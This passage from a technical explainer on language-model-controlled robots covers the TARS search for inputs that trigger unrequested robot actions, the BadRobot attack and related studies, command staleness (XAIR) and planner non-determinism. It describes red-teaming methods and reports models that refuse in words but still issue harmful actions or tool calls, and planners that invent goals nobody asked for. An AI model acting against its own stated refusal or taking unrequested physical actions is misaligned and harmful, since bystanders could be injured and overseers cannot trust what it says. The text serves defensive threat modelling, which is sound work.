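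where n is the number of trials for that action so far, m is the number that used that kind of text, and γ is a constant. The first term favours whatever has worked, and the second grows for kinds of text that TARS has neglected. An input earns the highest reward if it triggers the target action and nothing else.

This search can show that hints are enough to make a robot act, but a hint is close to a request. In the other search, therefore, the program that writes the inputs has no information about what the robot can do. It receives only an ordinary piece of text and an instruction to change it in some way, such as turning a statement into a quotation. When an input triggers a dance, for example, the scheduler receives only the label "channel A1". A separate language model then checks the input and the action, and rejects the pair if the text revealed the action. Without this separation,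 the tool would gradually learn to write disguised commands.

Many robots wave or nod regardless of what they are told. TARS first sends meaningless inputs, records how the robot responds, and does not count those actions in later tests. It also films the robot performing every action on command, for comparison with the test videos, and reads the robot's own logs where it can.

The logs mattered because motion capture alone could observe only 831 of the 1,783 actions triggered on the G1. In 855 of the other 952 cases, the robot had received a command it could not carry out in its current state, such as an order to walk when it was sitting down.

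Because a planner's answers vary from run to run, TARS replays each promising input six times in new sessions. Two replays have no preceding conversation, two follow harmless conversation, and two follow conversation meant to interfere.

### How much of each robot it reached

The experiment included more than 100,000 executions, but the exact number is uncertain. The study's abstract gives 133,400, which contradicts the figure of more than 134,000 in its introduction. In the main runs, TARS made 4,000 rounds on each of three robots and 2,000 rounds for each of seven characters that the K1 can play, and it repeated all of this with four different language models writing the inputs, for a total of 104,000 rounds. Replays and side experiments may account for the rest, but the paper does not list them fully enough to reconstruct either total. The same description yields 40 experimental settings,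 but Huang and colleagues report 44.

On the G1 and the Go2, TARS triggered every action on its list at least once. The study's headline result is that up to 94.1% of the G1's actions were "verified", meaning that at least one input reproduced the action in at least one of six replays. This figure measures how many actions can be triggered, but it does not measure how reliably they can be triggered. An input with a 10% chance of working on each run, independently of the others, would pass with a probability of 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%.

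The list of actions is also in doubt. A score of 94.1% corresponds to 16 out of 17 actions, but elsewhere the paper gives the G1 a list of 23. It also counts 42 actions in the robot's firmware, and 16 out of 42 would be 38%.

The share of promising inputs that worked again says more about dependability. It depended heavily on which model had written the inputs:

- On the AgiBot X2, between 78% and 100% worked again. TARS reached fewer of this robot's actions, but its finds there were stable.
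- On the G1, the range was 28% to 90%.
- On the Go2, it was 4% to 50%. This robot does something after nearly every input (at least 99.7% of them), so much of what looked like a discovery was its normal behaviour.
- On the K1, the result depended on the character. With one that Huang and colleagues call restrictive, and GPT-5 writing the inputs, only 9.5% of inputs moved the robot, but 79.7% of the promising ones worked again and they covered 68.4% of its actions.

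In a closer test on the G1, ten reproducible inputs produced the original action 71.7% of the time when repeated word for word. The rate fell to 55.9% after small changes in form, 50.0% after a paraphrase, and 11.7% after a change in meaning. A filter that blocks the exact wording of known triggers would therefore miss many reworded versions that still work.

In 1,600 attempts on the G1, TARS also produced 173 inputs that triggered two to five intended actions in the right order. Of these, 124 worked again in at least three of six replays. Sequences of three similar actions were the easiest to find. The K1's maker limits it to one action per request. Huang and colleagues report that they got round this limit, but all the success rates they publish for sequences come from the G1.

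### A rich language and a short list

The researchers sorted 1,388 inputs by type of failure. The K1's seven characters are combined here:

| Robot and planner | Translation failures | Misreadings | Invented goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1, as sold | 3 | 6 | 142 |
| Booster K1, as sold | 29 | 28 | 521 |
| AgiBot X2, as sold | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unitree G1 with a Gemini planner | 32 | 22 | 445 |
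| Unitree Go2 with a Gemini planner | 14 | 14 | 131 |

The robots in the last two rows are not commercial products. Huang and colleagues made them by connecting Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2 to the two Unitree machines, using instructions and action lists that they had reconstructed. These robots account for 658 of the 1,388 cases. Leaving them out does not change the pattern, since invented goals make up 91% of the remaining cases and 89% of all cases.

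Huang and colleagues trace the problem to a mismatch between the open-ended language people use and the robots' limited set of actions. The robots in the table have between 19 and 56 actions, and the software has to map whatever a person says to one of them or to none. The makers develop the planner to understand language and the execution software to carry out actions, but nothing in the process ensures that the two interpret a phrase the same way. The planner also sometimes adds a goal that the user never mentioned.

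The researchers found direct evidence of translation failures by reverse-engineering the translation logic. This logic can rely on pattern matching, which looks for strings that have the form of a command and cannot tell a command from a quotation of one. In one case, the planner reduced an excessive movement when a user asked for it directly, but the same value went through when it appeared in code the user had requested. The planner treated the code as text, and the translator executed it. Only the planner's judgement limited the movement. Joint limits like those recommended for the welding cobot would also have applied to the executed code.

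The short list of actions explains less about the invented goals, which make up most of the cases. If squeezing were the main cause, the length of the list should matter, yet the X2 has the longest list in the table and a single case. With the same 19 actions, the K1 produced no cases when it played a character called Ella and 140 when it played an alien. As a "cute pet" with 23 actions, it produced 349. The character seems to matter far more than the list, which points to the standing instructions. A manufacturer can change those much more easily than it can retrain a model.

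A robot that moves unasked may not be failing. A company selling a robot pet, for example, may want it to dance when someone mentions a party. TARS found repeatable triggers on the X2 with all four input-writing models, but the classification contains only one misalignment, presumably because the researchers regarded the other responses as reasonable. Before testing, a manufacturer needs to decide which actions the robot may perform unasked, which would probably include nodding but not punching.

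### Refusing in words and acting anyway

In an earlier experiment, *BadRobot*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave harmful instructions to language models that controlled robots. Each model's answer had one field for speech and another for actions. GPT-3.5-turbo could apologise and refuse in the speech field while putting the harmful action in the action field. The downstream software read only the action field, so the refusal had no effect on the robot.

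Compared with plain requests, an attack designed to exploit this gap between words and actions raised the rate of harmful actions from 25% to 66% with GPT-4-turbo and from 24% to 54% with GPT-4o. On real robot arms, the paper's attacks succeeded in 68.57% of trials on average, against 22.85% for plain requests. That average does not show how often an arm's movements contradicted its words. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap partly to safety training, which focuses more on ordinary language than on outputs that look like code.

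These models are old now, but newer ones have shown the same split between words and actions when they operate software. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found 219 cases in which a model refused in its text but made the forbidden tool call anyway, even though its instructions stressed safety. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared how five openly available models handled the same harmful requests with and without tools. Of the requests that a model refused in conversation, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe call once it had tools. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes models that decline only after they have issued the call. A robot that executed each command as it arrived would already have moved by the time such a model declined.

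The *BadRobot* attacker gets the action he asked for, but the users in the TARS cases asked for nothing, so the remedies differ. Zhang and colleagues compared the planner's words with its actions, which reduced the attack's success rate on one model, LLaVA-1.5, from 36% to 21%. The same comparison would not flag the X2's hug, because the robot said it could hug and then did. To catch that case, a check has to compare the action with what the user said.

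### Why no STRIDE category fits

An analyst who applies the six STRIDE categories to the G1's punch finds very little. There was no spoofing, because the user was genuine, and no tampering, because the planner's reply reached the translator unaltered. No information leaked, the robot remained available, and a good log would prevent anyone from denying what they did.

Elevation of privilege is the closest match, because text that the planner wrote for a person to read became able to move an arm. An analyst who asked which text could become commands might well have found the fault.

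The hug does not fit even there, because the user was entitled to ask for a hug, the planner was allowed to choose one, and the translator passed on exactly what the planner chose. Nobody had asked for the hug, but authentication and authorisation do not establish whether anyone requested an action.

These failures may not involve an attacker either. Huang and colleagues assume one in their threat model, but any dissatisfied customer could have told the G1 that its explanation was useless. The failures still belong in a threat model, which covers accidents too. STRIDE has no question that would lead an analyst to them. Requiring analysts to identify who asked for each command that reaches the controller, and in what words, would provide one.

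### Drawing the translator

The analyst also needs a place on the diagram to ask that question. In *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, the orchestrator translates the plan into a command inside the edge server's trust boundary. A team that examines only the boundary crossings will therefore see the plan arrive and the command leave, but not the translation.

The translator should therefore appear as a process of its own, with a trust boundary on either side, even if it is only a few lines of code inside a larger program. Language goes in and a command comes out, which meets Liu and colleagues' test for a boundary. Each failure in the study then has a place on the diagram:

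| Place | Question for the analyst | Failure it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Planner to translator | Which part of the planner's output can become a command? | The G1 punches because a punch appears in some code |
| Planner to translator | Which request does this action answer? | The X2 gives a hug that nobody asked for |
| Inside the translator | Do the limits on movement apply to the finished command? | A movement that the planner would have reduced goes through |
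| Translator to controller | Has the user confirmed a hazardous action? | The Go2 jumps forward without asking |
| Translator to controller | How many actions may one request produce? | The K1 performs a sequence |

The Go2's jump shows why it matters where a safeguard is placed. The robot normally asks for confirmation before it leaps forward, because it could hit someone. According to Huang and colleagues, it doesn't ask if the planner detects nothing dangerous in the conversation, although the translator may still find a jump in the planner's output. If the translator required the confirmation, every jump would need it.

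One simple repair is for the translator to accept commands only from a dedicated field and ignore everything in the spoken reply, including any code. That would have stopped the punch. But translation failures are only 78 of the 1,388 cases. In the other 1,310, the planner itself selected the action, so the command would have arrived in the proper field. To catch those, the translator needs the user's words, or at least a list of actions that require an explicit request, though a translator that interprets the user's words can misinterpret them. A fixed rule that certain actions always require confirmation avoids this, but the robot would ask more questions.

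The translator is also the best place for a log. If each entry recorded the user's words, the planner's output and the resulting command, an investigator could see where they diverged.

### What the tests leave open about harm

Huang and colleagues worked in a supervised laboratory with robots they owned and report no injuries or damage, but they show that people could be hurt. A humanoid that punches during a conversation about code could hit the person it is talking to, and a robot dog that leaps without warning could knock over a child.

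The figures do not show how likely this is. The published totals count an invented goal once, whether it ends in a nod or a kick, and many of the actions are gestures or sounds. Some triggered commands, such as the G1's 855 impossible ones, do not lead to any movement.

The tests cannot provide an accident rate either, because TARS searches for inputs that work and then concentrates on them. Ordinary conversation would presumably trigger fewer actions per sentence, but a robot in a shop or a home hears many more sentences. The search also takes little account of the robot's surroundings. It would record a forward jump the same way in an empty laboratory as in a crowded shop, and a command that was harmless when the planner issued it can become dangerous before the robot carries it out.

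A manufacturer could measure the risk better than outside researchers can. During ordinary use, it would need to log every action that no user requested, whether the robot moved, and how close the nearest person was.

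## Commands that arrive after the situation has changed

A command can reach the robot exactly as the planner issued it and still be wrong by the time the robot carries it out. D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of an assembly station. The conveyor has stopped while the station waits, and a planner built on a language model generates a command to restart it. This takes about a second, and the command may then have to wait for an operator's confirmation. In the meantime, someone pauses the line to clear a jam. The restart command still reaches the controller, well formed and from a legitimate source, but it could now start the conveyor while a person is working on it.

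A robot's decision can become wrong before it takes physical effect, a problem D'Agati and colleagues call the execution gap. The gap exists even with a perfect planner and no attacker.

Suppose the crate robot's planner finds a clear route in a camera image, inference and sending the command together take 1.2 seconds, and a person nearby walks at 1.6 metres per second. The person covers 1.6 × 1.2 = 1.92 metres before the command takes effect, so someone who was almost two metres from the route in the image may be standing on it when the robot sets off. If the command also waits 30 seconds for confirmation, the person could have walked about 50 metres, and the image no longer shows where anyone is.

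### From decision to effect

D'Agati and colleagues divide the time between the planner and the motor into five moments:

- At the decision, the planner chooses an action based on what it knows about the station.
- At validation, other software checks whether the action is admissible.
- At the last check, that software looks at the state of the station again.
- At release, it hands the command to the middleware, the programs that carry messages to the controller.
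- At the effect, the controller acts and the conveyor moves.

Software that checks the state before release can't take account of anything that happens afterwards, however short the remaining time is.

Security engineers know this as a race between the time of check and the time of use. In the classic case, a program checks that a user may write to a file, an attacker swaps the file for another, and the program writes to the wrong file. The usual fix is to combine the check and the use in one operation that nothing can interrupt.

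The same race affects language models that operate other software. *Mind the Gap: Time-of-Check to Time-of-Use Vulnerabilities in LLM-Enabled Agents* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined 66 tasks involving banking, travel, messages and office files. In 56 of them, an early step reads something that a later step assumes is unchanged. Merging such steps in the messaging tasks cut the average gap between check and use from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds. That leaves an attacker much less time, but it works because software controls both steps. A program that controls a robot can't keep a warehouse aisle unchanged the way it can lock a file.

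### Approvals that expire

A safety check also takes time, so it can lengthen the delay between choosing an action and carrying it out. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) studied this problem in five simulated software systems, including a wireless sensor network and a program that distributes jobs among servers. They applied a fixed rule to each action when the system proposed it and again eight simulation steps later. Depending on the system, between 3.4% and 24.7% of the actions that passed the first time would have failed the second time.

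Those rates don't carry over to robots, since the steps have no common length and none of the systems moves anything. The way Shraga and colleagues count time is more useful. They measure an approval's age from the observation behind it, so the time that a model spends on its verdict counts as well. They also let the lifetime of an approval depend on the situation:

lifetime = distance from the limit ÷ recent rate of change

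If a person is three metres from the robot's path and has been approaching at 1.5 metres per second, an approval to move would last two seconds, the time the person would take to reach the path at that speed. In the simulations, this rule reduced the share of expired approvals to between 0% and 1.8%. It is a rule of thumb, though, and a person who suddenly starts running could reach the path before the approval expires.

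Xie and Wei-Kocsis used a second model to check a robot car's commands, which raised the response time to eight or nine seconds. In eight seconds, the person in the warehouse walks almost 13 metres. A check on a plan's content can therefore be correct for the original scene but out of date by the time it finishes.

### A command with its conditions attached

D'Agati and colleagues propose to send each command together with the conditions under which it is valid. They provide a standard form for this, the Action Intent Schema (AIS), and a program called XAIR that enforces it. The restart command would go through these steps:

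1. The planner submits the command with the time of the decision, the period for which it stays valid, and the conditions it relies on. Here, the line must be in run mode and the gripper must be open.
2. XAIR checks that the decision is recent enough and that both conditions hold in its record of the station. It also notes the version of that record, a number that goes up when the state changes.
3. Just before release, the software checks the age, the conditions and the version again, and refuses the command if any of them is no longer right.
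4. The controller receives the command with the expected version number and executes it only if its own version is still the same.

An industrial controller works in scans, short cycles in which it reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs. It compares the version and starts the action within a single scan, so its own state can't change between the two steps. Databases and web servers have long used conditional updates of this kind. D'Agati and colleagues add a way for a planner that never communicates with the controller to specify the state its command depends on.

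XAIR checks only declared conditions. In one experiment, the restart command left out the condition about the line, and XAIR released the command after every pause. An operator can prevent this by giving each type of action conditions that the planner cannot remove. This is particularly important when the planner is a language model, which may declare a condition on one run and leave it out on the next.

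Stop commands need different treatment, because a late stop is usually better than none. XAIR never refuses a supervisory stop because it is old or because a condition has changed. When one arrives, XAIR also blocks earlier commands for the same machine that have not yet passed their last check. To test this, the experimenters held restart commands at their last check and sent a stop shortly after each one. Without the blocking rule, 238 of 330 restarts went out after the stop, compared with none when the rule was on. Emergency stops use a separate safety system and never pass through XAIR.

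### Why checking a copy leaves a gap

XAIR keeps a copy of the line's state, while the controller holds the original. When an operator pauses the line, the controller registers the pause first and the copy updates a little later. A restart command that XAIR checks during that delay will pass. Even if the copy were always up to date, someone could pause the line after the check, while the command was on its way. Faster software shortens these delays but cannot eliminate them.

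To measure the interval, D'Agati and colleagues submitted restart commands and paused the line at various times afterwards. Their six testbeds ranged from a single computer to a wide-area network and a pair of small embedded boards. They ran this test on the four that had an emulated controller with a scan every 10 milliseconds. For three of these four, the table gives the range of times at which at least half of the pauses came too late for XAIR but before the command took effect, so the conveyor command ran on a paused line.

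| Connection | Time from submission to pause |
|---|---|
| Emulated network on one server | 6 to 16 ms |
| Local wireless network | 20 to 40 ms |
| Wide-area network | 160 to 200 ms, the longest delay in the test |

On the emulated network, 567 of 1,100 restarts took effect on a paused line, although XAIR had checked every one. The experimenters chose when to pause the line, so this proportion does not estimate how often accidents would happen. The intervals in the table are more informative because they show how the danger grows with the distance between the copy and the controller.

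When the controller checked each command's version against its own, none of the 1,100 restarts took effect on a paused line, and every valid command still ran. D'Agati and colleagues point out that this result follows from the design, so it mainly confirms that the software works as intended. They repeated the test with OpenPLC, a program that turns an ordinary computer into an industrial controller. About one in six unchecked commands ran on a paused line, compared with none of 180 when the controller checked the version.

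The controller can make this guarantee only for the state it owns. If the restart also depends on which product the station is making, and the factory's production software keeps that information, the controller has only a copy, which may be out of date when it decides whether to restart.

### A pause that someone has undone

Many controllers already have an interlock, a rule that blocks a command unless certain conditions hold at that moment. An interlock that requires the line to be running would block a restart during a pause just as well as a version number does. But if the operator pauses and resumes the line before the command arrives, the interlock lets the command through because the line is running again. A controller that checks the version number would refuse the command because the number has gone up.

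In the experiments, the interlock let through 285 of 1,000 commands after a pause and resumption, while the version check let through none. Some of those 285 might have been harmless, since the line was running again. But an operator who has cleared a jam may also have moved a part, and the planner's information about the station would predate that change. In the warehouse, someone could replace the crate that the robot was about to fetch with another in the same place. A check that there is a crate within the gripper's reach would not detect the replacement.

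D'Agati and colleagues let each site decide whether a command should still be valid after an interruption. That is sensible, because refusing the command also has a drawback. The planner then has to look at the scene again and make a new decision.

### Refusing valid commands

A version number can also cause refusals that nobody wants. If it goes up whenever any sensor in the station reports a new value, an irrelevant temperature reading will invalidate the restart. On the emulated network, such a global version refused 12% of valid commands with 20 updates a second and 64% with 100. For updates that arrive at random, the expected rate is

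share refused = 1 − e^(−λΔ)

where λ is the number of updates per second that change the version and Δ is the time in seconds between the two readings of it. With 100 updates a second and 10 milliseconds between readings, the formula gives 63%. A slower computer increases Δ, and on a Raspberry Pi the global version refused 99% of valid commands at 100 updates a second.

The remedy is to count only relevant changes. When the version number covered only the values that a command depended on, irrelevant updates caused no refusals. But in 37% of cases with a recording from a hydraulic test rig, XAIR still refused a command that required the pressure to stay below a limit, because the pressure changed almost constantly without crossing it. Increasing the version number only when a condition became true or false caused no refusals, but it requires more computation. With 10,000 conditions to monitor,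 one arrangement of the store managed only about five updates a second, which makes the copy lag further behind.

These refusals give an attacker another way to stop a robot. Someone who can make one sensor send reports very often could keep invalidating commands under a global version, without sending a command or falsifying a reading. An engineer can accidentally cause the same problem by choosing a validity period shorter than the network delay. In one experiment, this led XAIR to refuse valid commands.

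Speed is less of an obstacle. On one core of a small embedded board, XAIR validated 148 to 168 commands a second, taking about 6 milliseconds for each. A planner that takes a second to make a decision needs a far lower rate.

The value of this protection depends mainly on how long commands wait. D'Agati and colleagues used the log of a workshop with many machines to calculate how often a machine's state would have changed after a decision. Within a minute, it would have changed in fewer than 1% of cases if decisions were spread evenly over the machines' idle time, and in 14% if they were made just as a machine became idle. Within an hour, the share ranged from about 5% to 43%. The figures come from one workshop, but they suggest that human confirmation deserves particular attention. Asking an operator to confirm a hazardous movement guards against unwanted movements, but the scene can change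 while the command waits, so the last check has to come after the confirmation.

### Batches of movements

A VLA usually produces movements in batches, known as action chunks. The model may compute the next batch while the robot carries out the current one. This avoids pauses, but *VLASH* (2025) explains that a batch the model planned for one interval then runs in a later one, when the robot and its surroundings have changed.

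In *VLALagBench*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculate how old the robot's information is when it moves. If the robot carries out n movements from each batch and inference takes as long as L movements, the average age of the image behind a movement is

average age = (n − 1) ÷ 2 + L

measured in movements. Suppose each movement lasts 50 milliseconds, inference takes 100 milliseconds, and the robot uses five movements per batch. The average is then 2 + 2 = 4 movements, or 200 milliseconds, and the last movement relies on an image that is 300 milliseconds old. In that time, the person in the warehouse walks about half a metre. Starting a new inference as soon as the previous one ends would reduce the average to 125 milliseconds, but the model then has to run more often.

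Such delays matter even when objects move slowly. In simulated tasks with a target moving at 0.1 metres per second, a 100-millisecond delay reduced the success rate from 71.5% to 40.5% in one task and from 86.5% to 74.0% in another. Real models can take longer than 100 milliseconds. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) reports measured inference times of 150 milliseconds for π0.5 and 206 milliseconds for SmolVLA.

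Inference is only part of the delay. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) reports about 50 milliseconds for a recorded camera image to reach the program, 62 for inference, and 15 between the command and the motion. Timing only the model in that system would miss about half of the total delay.

Researchers have found several ways to make VLAs cope better with late commands. *DynamicVLA* (2026) skips any movement whose intended time has already passed when the batch arrives. *PACT-VLA* (2026) produces several candidate batches and uses a later image to choose between them. *Chronos Policy* (Wang, Clark and Song, 2026) gives the model the time of each observation and of each movement it should produce. On a simulated conveyor with delays of up to 200 milliseconds, this model succeeded in 76.4% of trials, compared with 1.8% for an ordinary one.

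These methods help a robot hit a moving target, but they don't necessarily protect someone who steps in front of the robot. Skipping expired movements keeps the remaining ones on time, but they still come from an image in which the person may not appear. A VLA also has no obvious way to fill in a form like AIS, because it outputs a table of numbers without any conditions. The engineers have to supply the conditions, and the controller has to check them for each movement, not just once per batch.

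Robots with a readable plan can make the same mistake over a longer period. In an experiment in *PLanAR* (2026), a person took a piece of fruit from a robot's grasp and put it back on the table. Two planners that did not check the result of each step carried on as if the robot were still holding the fruit. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (Yuan, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes software that lets a language model queue new commands while the robot carries out earlier ones. The model can cancel commands that have not started, but it first has to detect that something has changed.

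### When the planner needs a minute

Some planners take far longer than a second. In *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning*, Iqbal (2026) simulated a robot moving through a building among pedestrians while an onboard language model interpreted a sign or a delivery request. When the model answered immediately, the robot made the wrong decision about signs in 25% of missions. Full reasoning reduced this to 1% but could take most of a minute on a robot's onboard computer.

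Stopping every time it waits for the model would make many missions late, so the robot continues with its old plan until a deadline. The deadline is the last moment when it can start braking without coming too close to a wall or to anyone whose path it has predicted. The robot's clock triggers the braking, so the robot brakes even if the model answers late or never. A new plan has to pass the same test before the robot adopts it.

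In Iqbal's 81,000 simulated missions, the robot never hit anyone while moving. Pedestrians programmed never to give way did walk into it after it had stopped, in 23% of the missions in the main experiment. The method also assumes that people move much like those in the data behind its predictions. Still, this deadline improves on a fixed validity period because it shortens when people are close and lengthens when the corridor is empty.

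### Adding time to the threat model

The six STRIDE categories do not lead an analyst to the restarted conveyor. The planner was genuine and had the right to issue the command, and nobody altered it. A digital signature on the command would still be valid an hour later. A data flow diagram does not help either, because its arrows show where data goes but not how long it takes.

An attacker who cannot forge a command may still be able to delay it, or to change the scene just after the robot has checked it. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) surveys attacks that slow a model down, and notes that a robot that acts late can collide with something or drop what it is carrying. An analyst can record a deliberate delay under denial of service, but only after asking how late each command can safely arrive.

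For every command that can cause movement, the threat model should therefore record the age of the decision, the state it relied on, and who can change that state in the meantime:

| What to record | Assembly station | Crate robot |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest age at the effect, counted from the observation | Inference, confirmation and transport | Inference, network delay and time in a queue |
| State that the decision relied on | The line is in run mode and the gripper is open | The crate is in place, the route is clear and bay 3 is empty |
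| Who can change that state | Operators and the production software | Anyone in the warehouse, and other robots |
| Best place for the last check | The controller, which owns the line state | The controller, using its latest sensor readings |
| What happens after a refusal | The conveyor stays still | The robot brakes, or lowers its load first |

A command's measured age also depends on the clocks used. If the planner's clock may differ from the checker's by up to a tenth of a second, a command with a two-second deadline has to expire after 1.9 seconds. Anyone who can change either clock can make an old command look new, so the clocks belong on the diagram as well.

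D'Agati and colleagues state that their results do not certify safety. XAIR checks whether the declared conditions still hold, and leaves force limits, collision avoidance and certified stops to the machine's safety system. The experiments used software controllers without a physical conveyor. The prototype does not authenticate the programs that send commands or update the state, and is designed for programs that may be faulty but are not malicious. An attacker who reached the network could submit a command with a false decision time.

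The controller at the assembly station can reliably refuse a stale command because every change to the line's mode goes through it. The crate robot can't rely on the same check, because people walk into an aisle without going through any controller. The aisle therefore has no version number, and even the newest camera image is already out of date. *Physical AI* concludes that a check on the plan cannot replace protection at the level of individual commands when conditions change. In the warehouse, that means obstacle sensors that can stop the wheels without waiting for the planner, and a speed low enough for the robot to stop within the sensors' range.

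## One instruction, different plans

An operator who says "take the crate to bay 3" twice may get two different plans, even if nothing in the warehouse changes. In *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems*, Byrd, Rivera and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of variation. They ran each planner ten times in an unchanged environment on each of ten tasks drawn at random from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores.

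### Ten tasks, ten runs each

The free planner used ReAct, a common method in which a language model picks one action, receives the result and then picks the next. The constrained planner, SCLPlan, adds conventional software to the language model. Engineers specify in a formal language what must be true before each action (its preconditions) and what the action changes. The language model translates the instruction into a goal in that language, and a search program looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. If the search finds nothing, the language model picks the next action and the software checks its preconditions. If one isn't met, for example because a cupboard door is closed, the search program looks for steps that would meet it.

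The table gives averages for five language models. The figure after each ± is the standard deviation across ten runs of the same task, averaged over the ten tasks.

| Model | Success, free (%) | Success, constrained (%) | Steps, free | Steps, constrained | Thousand tokens, free | Thousand tokens, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 3 ± 5 | 32 ± 32 | 27.5 ± 4.3 | 25.7 ± 7.0 | 42.8 ± 9.6 | 26.2 ± 15.1 |
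| Llama 8B | 7 ± 9 | 77 ± 39 | 31.1 ± 3.1 | 23.6 ± 11.5 | 48.3 ± 38.2 | 12.4 ± 13.6 |
| Llama 70B | 36 ± 24 | 89 ± 13 | 26.6 ± 7.0 | 18.0 ± 7.5 | 26.9 ± 7.2 | 9.6 ± 4.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43 ± 39 | 100 ± 0 | 24.3 ± 8.3 | 11.1 ± 3.1 | 33.9 ± 16.2 | 1.7 ± 0.1 |
| GPT-4o | 60 ± 31 | 100 ± 0 | 24.5 ± 6.7 | 11.1 ± 4.5 | 23.1 ± 10.4 | 3.8 ± 4.0 |

The standard deviation is zero for a task that always succeeds or always fails, and about 50 points for one that succeeds half the time. GPT-4o-mini's standard deviation of 39 points therefore means that the free planner often succeeded at a task on one run and failed at it on another. Low variation doesn't always mean good performance. Llama 3B varied least because it failed 97% of the time.

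The constraints made the two smallest models more successful but less repeatable. Byrd and colleagues report that the three larger models became more repeatable on every measure, but Llama 70B's step count did not. Even when every run succeeded, the number of steps varied.

Much of the improvement came from having the search program choose actions instead of the language model. With the two GPT models, the program chose 77% to 81% of the actions in the 134 ALFWorld test tasks. On 16 harder tasks in another simulator, such as cooking an egg without a "cook" action, it chose only 2% to 6%. The repeated runs covered only the ALFWorld tasks, so they do not show how repeatable the constrained planner is when instructions are vaguer.

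People who use such robots notice the variation. In *SHRIMP*, Schroder, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 35 people to plan kitchen tasks for a two-armed robot by typing instructions, which GPT 5.1 turned into plans. Six reported that similar prompts produced different plans. Sometimes a new plan failed because it put the steps in a different order, which left an arm where it could not reach its target. One participant did not understand why they were "successful the first trial but unsuccessful the other two despite giving the same prompts".

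Schroder and colleagues attribute the different plans to the non-determinism of language models. But the model also received the position of every object from camera software that was sensitive to daylight, so its input could differ even when the typed instruction was the same. Engineers use "non-determinism" for different outputs from identical input, for differences in the input, and for changes to the model itself, although each needs a different remedy.

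### The same input

A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software around it turns the scores into probabilities and usually draws a token at random:

probability of token i = e^(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Here z is a token's score and T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the crate robot can pass a pillar on either side, "left" scores 2, "right" scores 1, and no other token is plausible. The plan will contain "left" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 88% at 0.5. At temperature zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score. The draw matters because each token becomes part of the input for the next. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains how one different token can lead to a different action, then a different observation, and so on through the task.

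A model's scores can vary slightly between runs, so temperature zero does not guarantee repeatable output, although developers commonly assume it does. Computers round their results as they add, so the order of the numbers can change the total. With rounding to three digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost in the rounding. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

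A server processes requests from many customers in batches, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the batch size affects the order in which numbers are added. Other people's requests can therefore change the last digits of the scores that the robot's model gives to possible next tokens. This usually has no effect, but if two tokens have nearly equal scores, the model may choose a different one. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of processors also matter, and that models which reason at length are affected most, because an early difference changes all the reasoning after it.

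Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* drew wide attention to the problem. According to *The Unseen Variable*, an account of that work, the lab ran one prompt 1,000 times on a Qwen model at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. After the lab made the order of additions independent of the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random draws, does not guarantee repeatable answers from a model on someone else's server. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that OpenAI's answers to thousands of requests with fixed seeds still diverged, though only at a few points in the text. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) suggests that an attacker could use this variation to infer a provider's hardware, batch size or load.

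### Nearly the same input

A planner that gave identical answers to identical prompts could still give different answers to "take the crate to bay 3" and "bring the crate to bay 3". Setting the temperature to zero doesn't prevent this, because the model computes different token scores for the two prompts from the start. In replay tests on the Unitree G1, known triggers did not always work again when repeated word for word, and they worked less often when paraphrased.

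The operator's wording is only part of the robot's input. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) points out that two records of past actions and observations can support the same conclusion about the world but still lead a language model to different actions, because the records differ in order, length or format. The crate robot's prompt includes a scene description and a record of earlier tasks, so it will rarely be the same twice.

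Sometimes the instruction itself allows several plans. *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (Yin, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who asks for a drink when both Coke and Sprite are available. The method separately estimates how clear the instruction is, how familiar the task is, and how likely the plan is to succeed, so the robot can ask a question when the instruction is unclear.

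### A different model under the same name

A hosted model can change without any action by the robot's maker. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by a company that sells AI tools, warns that providers update weights and server settings without notice. It says some providers include a "fingerprint" field in their responses to reveal such changes. Byrd and colleagues also warn that the same prompt can produce very different behaviour after a model update. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* notes that, even without an update, the same openly available model performs differently at different hosting companies. Setting the temperature to zero does not prevent changes after an update, because it fixes only how the software chooses from the model's scores, and an updated model produces new scores.

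| Source of variation | How to detect it | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Send exactly the same prompt many times | Fix the seed and the order of additions on a server the maker controls |
| Small changes in the input | Reword the instruction and reorder the scene description | Use a fixed format for the scene, and ask about unclear instructions |
| A changed model | Repeat a fixed set of prompts at regular intervals and compare the results | Keep a copy of the weights, or contract for a fixed version |

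### Working out rare failures

Suppose the planner returns an unsafe plan for 1% of instructions. If p is the failure rate, the chance of at least one failure in n instructions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each instruction independently has a 1% chance of producing an unsafe plan, the chance of at least one unsafe plan in 200 instructions is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A robot that received 200 instructions a day would get through a day without an unsafe plan only about once a week.

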